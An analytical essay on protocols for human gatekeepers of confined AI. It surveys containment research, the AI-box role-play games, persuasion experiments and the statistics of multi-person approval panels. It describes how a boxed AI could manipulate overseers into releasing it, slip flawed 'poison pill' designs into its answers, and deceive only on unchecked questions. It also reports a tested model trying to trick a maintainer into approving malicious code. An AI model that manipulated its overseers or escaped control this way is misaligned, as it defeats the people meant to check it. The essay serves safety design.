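# Gatekeeper protocols for confined AI: can procedure protect human overseers from manipulation?

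## Why the people guarding a confined AI are a weak point

A confined AI, also called a boxed AI, is an AI system that its operators have cut off from the outside world except for a controlled channel to people. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as the same thing. Operators confine a system when they want to study or use it before they know whether its goals are safe. A gatekeeper is a person whose decision helps determine whether the AI gets out or gets more access. A gatekeeper protocol is a set of rules for the people around the AI, meant to keep it from talking them into something they would regret.

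The simplest confined AI to think about is the oracle, which is only allowed to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Part of the oracle's appeal is political. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but all of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

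Operators can restrict the machine itself in many ways. They can give it no arms or motors, put it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), bury the cage in a concrete bunker and, as Armstrong suggests, surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. He prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock through a blinking light, but it could not break down a wall without limbs.

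Isolating a computer is difficult. A computer can emit radio waves just by moving electrons around its processor, as the philosopher John Danaher notes in his summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for IEET, a think tank. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Babcock and colleagues looked into the major software tools for isolating programs and learned that people had found critical vulnerabilities in all of them within the previous two years.

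Engineers at least know what kind of problem these gaps in containment are. The reader (the person who sees the AI's answers, whether or not they can release it) is a different kind of problem, because the reader is there on purpose. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his argument that a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful. Closing every channel would make the AI safe but leave it unable to give answers. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes Bostrom's line that human beings "are not secure systems", and confining the AI does not protect the reader from the influence of what it writes.

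### Why good intentions are no defence

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard the human part of an oracle project as exceptionally vulnerable, and Armstrong explains why in the companion paper. If the AI reasons a thousand times faster than a person, a gatekeeper who spends one minute typing a reply gives it the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours to research and draft its next message. Whoever runs the AI can also save it when it performs best and reload that version every time. Copies of the AI trained in different skills can work together without the slow sharing of information that holds human committees back. Armstrong therefore advises picturing the AI as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people, perfectly coordinated and working at high speed.

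Armstrong thinks the usual remedy for a corruptible guard, hiring a better person, fails here because the AI can exploit genuine altruism. It can offer a world without poverty, hunger, war or disease. While a selfish gatekeeper has to decide whether a bribe is worth losing a job and perhaps going to prison, a conscientious one weighs the patients who will die this month against the chance that release goes badly. That is a respectable way to think, but the AI supplies the estimates of both the deaths and the risk, and its estimate of the deaths may even be right.

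Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, and it can be hard to tell apart from honest argument. An oracle might accurately describe a real cure while understating the risk of its own release, and the gatekeeper would have no easy way to separate the honest part from the misleading one. Armstrong expects the AI to go beyond appeals to one person's conscience and also exploit rivalries between people and weaknesses in the institution that employs them.

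This argument appeals mostly to imagination. Armstrong asks his readers to suppose that they were in the box with these resources, and observes that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out. His evidence is a handful of role-plays in which a human playing the AI persuaded some human gatekeepers to let it out. The argument also requires the AI to have goals that release would serve. Babcock and colleagues base this on the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any goal leads an advanced AI to seek self-preservation and resources along the way. They allow that the thesis may be false, but say that it would still give a sort of upper bound on how hard the problem is. It seems right to design a protocol on the assumption that the AI will try to get out.

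*Superintelligence 13* reports two critics who find the whole worry overdone. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book mostly favourably, wanted more thought about pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to change the algorithms of any AI whose decisions people disliked. Both replies assume that somebody the AI has been talking to will want to act, but a successful persuader would already have talked them out of it. Armstrong adds that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off, even if it never argues with anyone about the switch.

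### Two ways to fail

A hospital laboratory might ask an oracle an ordinary question, such as which of twelve candidate antibiotics to test first when it has the money to test only one properly.

In a release failure, the AI persuades its overseers to give it more access. For example, the oracle names compound 7, then adds that it could be far more certain with a live link to the hospital's records, and that patients are dying while the laboratory relies on guesses. The head of the laboratory approves the link.

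In an answer failure, the AI stays confined, but people act on an answer that it chose to serve its own ends. Here the oracle names compound 7 and says nothing else. It favours compound 7 because large-scale production will need complicated control software, which the company will ask the oracle to write. The drug works, and the company builds a factory that runs on code with a hidden function that no one there can find. Armstrong uses the term "poison pills" for brilliant technology with a flaw that people cannot detect.

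A protocol can prevent the first failure and do nothing about the second. If the hospital takes away the laboratory head's power to approve links, the plea for access fails, but the factory still gets built. According to Armstrong, even an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" could use its answers to push human development in a direction of its choosing.

Answer failure is also harder to notice than the release of an AI, which usually happens at a specific moment with a specific person's approval. A self-serving answer can pass for good advice for years, and in the antibiotic case most of it is good advice.

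### The four choices in any protocol

A gatekeeper protocol must specify who reads the AI's answers, what those readers are shown, who decides what to do, and who or what checks them. In slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), James Babcock asked which of an AI's outputs people may look at, and which people may look at them. He thought the answer depended on how persuasive the AI might be. The classifiers of the day, which sort pictures or text into categories, posed no risk.

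The reader of the oracle's answer to the antibiotic question could be one chemist, the whole laboratory, or everyone on the hospital's mailing list. Babcock rates publishing an output as much riskier than showing it to developers. A larger audience gives the oracle more people to try to manipulate, some of whom have never been warned, and Babcock and colleagues list messages that reach untrained staff among the dangers a containment plan must address. But a chemist who reads the answer alone has nobody to tell her if she starts to sound odd.

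The laboratory also has to choose whether to show the chemist only the number 7 or the number with a page of reasons. The AI could use that page to plead for the hospital link, but the chemist might also spot a mistake in the chemistry there, so removing the page has a drawback. Babcock's slides give two rules of thumb for this choice. Information is safer when the AI controls it less directly, and output is safer when the AI has optimised it for a known objective other than persuasion. By those rules, a ranking from a system that the laboratory trained only to predict measured drug activity would be better than an essay arguing for compound 7.

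The laboratory has two separate decisions to make: whether to test compound 7 and whether to grant the link. The power to grant the link is called release authority. The hospital can give release authority to the head of the laboratory, split it among three people who must all sign, or hand it to a board that never sees an answer. The decision to test compound 7 is harder to reassign, because asking for an answer is pointless unless someone acts on it. Rearranging release authority therefore does little against answer failure.

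The last step is to check the answer. A second chemist could do this, or a screening system, which is another AI that blocks the first one's answers, comments on them or warns the reader. Armstrong describes a check that needs no second AI. The operators ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick a thousand of the questions at random and solve them by hand. They have to pick afterwards because an AI that can tell which questions are tests can be honest only on those.

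Armstrong thinks this would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, and he is partly right. If all thousand answers are sound, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers are bad. But an oracle that misleads people once in 10,000 answers would still pass about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000), because a random thousand would usually contain none of its bad answers. The hospital also has a more basic problem, because it can't check the answer to its question. To learn whether compound 7 was the best choice, it would have to test all twelve compounds, and it went to the oracle because it could not afford to.

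### What to ask of a protocol

The test for every design is what assumptions it relies on, how much it reduces the AI's usefulness, and whether those assumptions still hold as the ability gap grows. The ability gap is how much better the AI is at persuasion and deception than its overseers and the systems helping them.

Rules that require a set number of approvals tend to rest on unstated assumptions. If the hospital requires three signatures for the link, it assumes that an argument that persuades one signatory will not persuade the other two.

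Confinement that makes an AI hard to use can weaken security, because it gives people a reason to bypass the safeguards. Babcock and colleagues worry about a system that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to security to get around a limitation. Danaher likewise notes Bostrom's concern that some sponsors and developers will not tolerate the loss of function that confinement brings. If each answer takes the hospital three weeks and four committees, somebody will sooner or later skip the procedure for a question they consider an exception.

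The ability gap is where most of the disagreement lies. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gathered more than fifty confinement measures into one layered scheme on the model of a nuclear power plant. He concluded that together they could have a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI, but might not be enough for a superintelligent one. He also proposed to ration the questions. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error and the operators ask only 1,000 questions, they have about a 90% chance of getting through without one. (It is the same sum that let the misleading oracle past the checkers.)

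That calculation depends entirely on the 1 in 10,000 figure. If a more persuasive AI raised the chance of disaster to 1 in 100 per answer, the probability of surviving 1,000 questions would drop to about 0.004%. Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because it treats each answer as an independent risk, and an AI that chooses when to deceive can give 999 honest answers while it waits for the question that matters. Turchin does not expect rationing questions to help with the most capable AIs. In his view, an oracle with an IQ of 100 would be globally safe after a billion runs, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question. He admits that IQ is not really meaningful at that level.

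A protocol that fails once the AI is far more capable than its overseers can still be worth having. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, offered his confinement protocol as something that might delay harm while people benefit from the AI, and elsewhere he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a tool for testing AI systems until their designers find something more robust. On this view, a protocol needs a stated range of AI abilities within which it works, and its operators need a way to tell when the AI has exceeded that range. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an AI that deceives well enough to exceed the range may also be able to hide that it has.

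## How strongly people can be persuaded

Armstrong's evidence that a persuasive enough talker could get out of the box was a handful of role-plays in which a human played the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work MIRI supports, started these games in 2002. He kept meeting people who wanted to seal an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. He told them that an AI much smarter than any human would talk the programmers into letting it out, and they replied that they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay them if they still refused at the end.

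### The AI-box games

The first two games had almost no rules beyond secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game. He said he had followed the AI player's rules all along and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner.

Under the written rules, a single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI. The players communicate only by text, and the gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the other player real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper doesn't have to argue well, and may simply refuse or step out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Afterwards the players publish only the result, unless both agree to say more.

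Some of these rules put the gatekeeper at a disadvantage. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. Gatekeepers may not talk to friends during the game or require the AI to convince a committee. If they test the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result.

Other rules make the game harder for the AI player, who cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game covers release failure but not answer failure, since a gatekeeper who refuses every plea for release still wins after building whatever the AI designs.

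Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. Both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games. People had started to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose, he won one game and lost the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

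Others have tried since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player known as Tuxedage reported two victories in 2013, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. The game Tuxedage won as the AI had altered rules that forbade the gatekeeper to check Facebook or answer every message with "k". Tuxedage also reported one loss in January of that year and two more in September. Despite winning as the AI, Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default. At the time of that win, Tuxedage believed that only two people had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, and then added a third case after hearing of it.

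In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described a more recent game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had been so sure of winning that playing seemed a waste of time, but gave in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the players had not followed Yudkowsky's recommendation to announce the game publicly beforehand. Readers replied with their own stories, including one about a game from around 2015 that the gatekeeper won "with ease".

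### How much the games are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and five gatekeepers are too few to estimate a release rate precisely. If they were a random sample of some larger group, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%.

The gatekeepers were self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI in a box and could not imagine how it would persuade them. Later gatekeepers mostly played out of curiosity. Tuxedage's opponent, known as SoundLogic, wanted to play because he could not think what kind of argument might persuade him. People who volunteer to find out whether a stranger can persuade them may be easier to persuade than a guard who treats the job as routine.

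In a comment on Datawitch's post, a gatekeeper who had won wondered whether other winners bother to report it. Suppose gatekeepers really give in 5 times in 100, and players write up every release but only one refusal in ten. The public would then hear about 5 releases and 9 or 10 refusals, and would conclude that gatekeepers give in about a third of the time.

The secrecy is sensible because every reader could decide that what Yudkowsky said wouldn't have worked on them, and learn nothing about what would. Datawitch adds that players would hold back if they expected an audience. But secrecy also hides why a gatekeeper gave in. Some gatekeepers care about AI risk and might like the public to hear that an AI got out, a reason to lose that no real guard would have. One of Datawitch's commenters suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions about it, such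 as whether the gatekeeper lost for this reason. Something similar happened with the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic, when another person read the log and confirmed that it followed the rules.

Bets might be better evidence than testimony. Another commenter offered to play gatekeeper against anyone, betting $10,000 to the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with better than a 9% chance of getting out would profit on average by accepting. In Yudkowsky's games, both gatekeepers with $10 or $20 to gain let the AI out, while two of the three with large sums to lose did not. Five games are too few to establish that stakes matter, though they probably do.

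The strongest reason to take the games seriously is that a person played the AI. If a human can talk a gatekeeper into letting the AI out in an evening, the argument goes, a superhuman AI surely could too. Critics answer that the gatekeeper knows nothing terrible will happen when the AI gets out, so giving in has almost no consequences. Datawitch agrees but replies that the game is also much easier on the gatekeeper than the real job would be, because it lasts two hours instead of a working life and the AI player cannot escape through a technical flaw. I don't see how anyone could tell from the games which of these differences matters more, and Datawitch doesn't claim to.

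If the reports of these games are honest, some people who sincerely believed they could always say no were persuaded to say yes by an ordinary human over text. A protocol should therefore not treat a gatekeeper's confidence as a safeguard.

We can learn very little about protocols from Yudkowsky's experiments, because the rules removed nearly everything a protocol would add. A real gatekeeper could ask a colleague, wait a day before deciding, or have someone else test a cure the AI offers. Yudkowsky saw this and listed some variants for others to try, since he did not have time to run them himself. In one, the AI has to convince a majority of a committee, or all of it. In another, the AI can speak secretly to each member, who may then report the conversation to the rest truthfully or falsely. His three releases don't show whether a rule requiring three signatures would have stopped him.

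### Persuasion measured

Measurements of how strongly people can be persuaded have to come from experiments on ordinary persuasion rather than on confined AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

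Three of the experiments concerned British policy. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six turns, and participants could leave after the second turn.

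The researchers sought skilled human opponents. Besides members of the public, they recruited the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised on the platform and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

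The AI models were still more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers. Pooling the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a conversation with a persuasive AI moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The championship debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment, the canvassers moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI did. No individual human persuader did better than the AI.

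In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They also made a slower version of the AI, which had to keep its messages about as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
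|---|---|---|---|
| Championship debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached championship debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Holding the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by about a third, leaving it tied with championship debaters who had been coached in its methods. This is the paper's most encouraging result for protocol designers, but it is easy to misread. The slowed AI still moved people by roughly ten points, and few laboratories would let a debater that persuasive argue with staff all day about whether to release a confined system.

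Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Humans who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The researchers say they do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a larger number might make it more likely that one suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

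Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. That distinction is right in principle, but someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes has little chance to inspect any of them.

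In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group had an unrelated conversation. Compared with that group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

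Donating is a better measure of persuasion than a rating scale, because participants gave up their own money. But they gave only pence, to a well-known charity they had nothing against. Guards have been told not to do what the AI wants, and most of them would lose more than a pound by doing it.

The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

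### Whether the laboratory result carries over

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that the AI models beat the experts in the lab but doubts that they would outside it. Linch's best guess is that AI systems are better at persuasion than the median human but worse than the median professional doing the job they were trained for, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating.

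Linch lowers the estimate for two reasons. First, the experiments were contrived, and Linch thinks that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the donation result, since a decision about fractions of a pound may tell us little about decisions involving larger sums. Second, AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect in the world than one would expect if the systems were as good as professionals. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the limited experimental evidence, with moderate uncertainty. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if these models are superhuman persuaders, we ought to see them at work, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence that we do.

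Linch also gives reasons why laboratory studies might underestimate how persuasive AI is. Academic studies lag behind the newest models, and researchers face ethical and practical limits on what they can ask a model to do. OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and these ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. According to Linch, when researchers from Zurich secretly deployed the same model on the forum itself, it performed at about the 98th percentile of real users. It also lied about who it was, claiming for instance to be a trauma counsellor. Linch acknowledges that the Zurich study was unethical, but an AI trying to escape confinement would not be limited by research ethics.

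The argument from missing real-world effects seems strong for elections but much weaker for gatekeepers. An election campaign has to find people, get their attention and keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that an AI may be unable to reach its targets at all, and that a sustained 14-minute conversation is hard to obtain outside a paid survey. A gatekeeper is paid to read what the AI writes, which gives the AI the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

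Linch also defines persuasion very broadly, to include mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships and founding new ideologies, as well as deceiving somebody in conversation. An AI could be mediocre at persuasion in this broad sense and still be excellent at the one skill a boxed AI needs, influencing a particular reader through text. Forethought's estimate is therefore a useful correction to the idea that AI can already talk anyone into anything, but it doesn't measure how safe a gatekeeper is.

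### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

The more serious problem with applying these experiments to a gatekeeper is that they measured changes in opinion, which can be small, whereas a gatekeeper either approves the release or doesn't.

Suppose we rate gatekeepers' willingness to release the AI on the same scale from 0 to 100. They start at an average of 10 and approve release only above 50. If the AI moves them all by 14 points, the shift seen in the policy experiments, the average rises to 24 and the typical gatekeeper still refuses without much difficulty.

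Even if the typical gatekeeper would still refuse, others might not. If the gatekeepers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 (so that about two thirds of them are within 20 points of the average), then roughly 2 in 100 would have approved the release before the conversation, and roughly 10 in 100 would approve it afterwards. If the standard deviation were 10, only about 1 in 200 would approve it afterwards. All these numbers are invented except the 14 points, but they illustrate why a project would need to know about its most persuadable gatekeeper, whereas the experiments are mainly informative about the average participant.

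It is also doubtful that the 14 points apply to a guard. The participants in the policy experiments had no duty to keep their original opinion and faced no consequences for changing it. They did not know that they were talking to an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The persuaders were coached, but nobody had trained the participants to resist. A guard has a rule and can follow it without winning the argument. Yudkowsky's rules allow the guard to answer, "You may well be right, and I'm still not letting you out." The rule is there so that the guard does not have to reconsider the question each time somebody raises it.

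In August 2026, AISI disclosed an attempt of this kind in its *Incident Report*. A model under test tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

Other differences favour the AI. The participants talked for about 15 minutes, while a gatekeeper may talk to the same AI every working day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among their unanswered questions. The AI can also try again after each failure, and it needs only one approval.

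That approval doesn't have to reflect a lasting change of mind. After SoundLogic let Tuxedage out in their game, another reader asked him whether he stood by the decision. He was unsure at first, but after more thought he said he did not. He didn't consider it a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while, and he suggested that Tuxedage had put him into a temporary "let the AI out of the box phase". That phase would have been long enough for a real AI to get out.

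The fading of the effects in September 2026 is therefore not much comfort if a gatekeeper can approve a release on the spot. Requiring the gatekeeper to wait and confirm the decision later would help, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect only right after the conversation and again months later. How much of it would remain after a night's sleep or a week is unknown, and those are the delays a working laboratory might accept.

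For answer failure, the experiments are a much closer match. The chemist who asks the oracle which antibiotic to test wants an answer she can act on, as her job requires, and is not guarding anything. If she slightly prefers compound 4, the oracle only has to move her opinion a few points towards compound 7, using a page of technical claims that she has no time to check. It does not have to make her break a rule or change her mind about anything she cares about. The participants in the policy experiments were in much the same position, and they were poor at noticing which claims were false.

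## Several gatekeepers who must agree

Yudkowsky's game left the decision to release the AI to one person. The obvious fix is to require every gatekeeper to approve, so that the AI must persuade even the least persuadable of them, rather than only the most persuadable, as it would if any gatekeeper on the rota could release it. How much this helps depends mostly on whether a single argument can work on the whole committee.

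### Ways to share the decision

Suppose the hospital's oracle asks again for a live link to patient records. Under unanimous release, everyone on the panel must sign. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n gatekeepers are enough, so a panel of five might need three or four signatures. *The AI Box Box*, a proposal from an online forum, also applies unanimity to the AI's statements, requiring a committee to agree unanimously before it passes on even a brief statement based on what the AI said.

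A laboratory can enforce a k-of-n rule with a cryptographic method called secret sharing. For a rule of two, the release code is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each gatekeeper gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the code, while one point is compatible with every possible code. A rule of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Working versions do this in modular arithmetic. Even with unlimited computing power, the AI could not work out the code from too few points, but it could still persuade enough gatekeepers to hand over their points.

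Unanimity gives each member a veto over release. A stricter design also lets any member shut the AI down on suspicion. If each of five gatekeepers has a 30% chance of noticing a manipulative conversation, and they notice independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one does. But if each raises a false alarm in 2% of honest sessions, the panel will shut the AI down in about one honest session in ten.

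False alarms wear people out. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a case at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system there produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards apparently got tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of the storage building for some time before anyone checked.

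The crews who launch American nuclear missiles don't have a veto of this kind. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, a launch takes votes from two separate two-person crews, so one crew cannot launch alone. But if one crew tries to block an authorised launch, several others together can override it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains why with the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. A hospital can usually tolerate a link that arrives a month late, so it can accept vetoes that a missile force can't.

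### The benefit if gatekeepers fail independently

Suppose the AI persuades each gatekeeper with probability p, independently of the others. Then it persuades all n with probability p^n. With p = 0.5, it persuades everyone on a panel of five about 3% of the time and everyone on a panel of ten about 0.1% of the time.

For a k-of-n rule, we add up the chances that the AI persuades exactly k gatekeepers, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. The chance of exactly i is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For the table below, we assume that p = 0.5 for a harmful request and that each gatekeeper has a 90% chance of approving a request that deserves approval.

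| Signatures needed, out of five | Harmful request succeeds | Deserving request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 19% | 92% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |

Unanimity gives by far the best protection, but the hospital would turn down about two good requests in five. A majority rule is no better than a single gatekeeper when the AI has a 50% chance of persuading each person, and it is worse when the chance is higher. At 60%, the AI persuades a majority of five gatekeepers 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

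The top row of the table matters even to a panel that requires five signatures, because the AI has a 97% chance of persuading at least one of the five. That person may be able to do harm without the others' approval, for example by carrying a message out of the building or building something the AI has designed.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made a related argument about the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He compared extra guards to extra aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but every extra engine might also catch fire and bring down the plane. Likewise, each extra guard might be working for the attackers, and each extra gatekeeper who reads the AI's messages is one more person it might recruit. One response is to keep the people who decide from seeing any of those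 messages.

### Arguments that work on everyone

The figure of 3% depends on independence, which is hard to believe in here. A shared weakness is a flaw that makes several gatekeepers fail together. Let c be the probability that the AI has an argument that works on everyone on the panel. When it has no such argument, it persuades each gatekeeper separately with probability q. The panel then fails with probability

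c + (1 − c)q^n.

If c = 0.2 and q = 0.375, a gatekeeper working alone still gives in half the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5), so only the results for panels change.

| Gatekeepers, all of whom must agree | Failure if independent | Failure with shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 13% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

Adding gatekeepers cannot bring the failure rate below 20%, because in a fifth of cases the AI can say something that persuades them all. A hospital that had tested its staff only one at a time could not tell which column applied to it.

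Once a panel has three or four members, reducing c helps more than adding members. If the hospital could halve c to 0.1 without changing q, five gatekeepers would fail about 11% of the time, whereas doubling the panel to ten would leave the failure rate at 20%. Even a small c matters for a large panel. With c = 0.02 and each gatekeeper still giving in half the time, ten gatekeepers fail about 2% of the time, twenty times the rate for independent gatekeepers.

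The case for requiring unanimity is also weaker when gatekeepers share weaknesses. With c = 0.2, a four-of-five rule fails about 26% of the time, compared with 21% for five of five. If approvals of good requests remain independent, the four-of-five rule also lets through 92% of them, compared with 59% under unanimity. A hospital that thought its gatekeepers were this much alike might reasonably require only four signatures and work on making the gatekeepers less alike.

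The same limit appears in the theory of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors are each right more often than not, and err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But suppose a fifth of cases mislead every juror, and in the rest each juror is right 87.5% of the time. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall, but no jury of any size can be right more than 80% of the time.

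Unlike Condorcet's jurors, gatekeepers face a confined AI that can choose its argument to fool them. If they must all agree, the AI has a strong incentive to look for an argument that works on all of them. The panel's value of c therefore depends on the AI as well as the panel, and a better persuader will probably raise it.

### Where shared weakness comes from

One reason the same plea may sway every gatekeeper is that they share values. A hospital hires people who care about patients and probably trains them all in the same way. Armstrong expected pleas about preventable deaths to work on conscientious guards, and everyone on a hospital panel might be conscientious. Adding a fourth doctor would do little to reduce this risk. An outsider with no medical background might help more, although she would find it harder to spot a mistake in the chemistry.

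Gatekeepers with different values can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Suppose the oracle estimates that the link would save forty lives a month. A doctor, an accountant and a security officer could each weigh that number differently and all approve the link. They would all be wrong if the true figure were two. The hospital needs at least one estimate that does not come from the oracle.

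Discussion can spread a mistake that began with one person. Suppose the AI has a 0.5 probability of persuading each of five gatekeepers independently. They then meet, and whenever three or four of them favour release, they persuade the rest half the time. The chance that all five agree to release the AI rises from 3% to about 27%, although the AI has become no more persuasive. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is familiar from committees. An AI that understood the panel could start by persuading the weakest member and rely on her to persuade her colleagues, who have less reason to distrust her than the AI.

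Finally, gatekeepers may be less careful because they expect their colleagues to be careful. Sagan calls this social shirking. Bunn and Sagan cite the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army major who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in November 2009. Before the attack, a counter-terrorism task force had found emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist. Its San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his further messages, and neither was.

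*Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of team monitoring, reaches a similar conclusion even though nobody in the model misunderstands anything. Each new member leads the others to put in less effort, and a larger team can end up less reliable than a smaller one. The team stays reliable only if a slight drop in effort saves each member a lot of work, because then nobody cuts back much. Reading a long transcript closely doesn't fit this condition, because it is tedious throughout and a gatekeeper can save much time only by skipping much of it.

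Shirking alone would have to be severe to make a unanimous panel worse than one person. If a lone gatekeeper gives in 50% of the time, each member of a panel of five would have to give in more than 87% of the time for the panel to do worse (0.87^5 is about 0.5). A rise from 50% to 70% per member is easier to imagine, and it would raise the panel's failure rate from 3% to 17%.

### Keeping gatekeepers apart

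One response to the last two problems is to isolate the gatekeepers from each other. People who followed the AI-box games have proposed several ways to do this. In one, hidden gatekeepers read the conversation between the AI and a first gatekeeper, have no other contact with either, and must also agree before the AI gets out. In the strictest version, neither the AI nor the first gatekeeper knows that the hidden gatekeepers exist.

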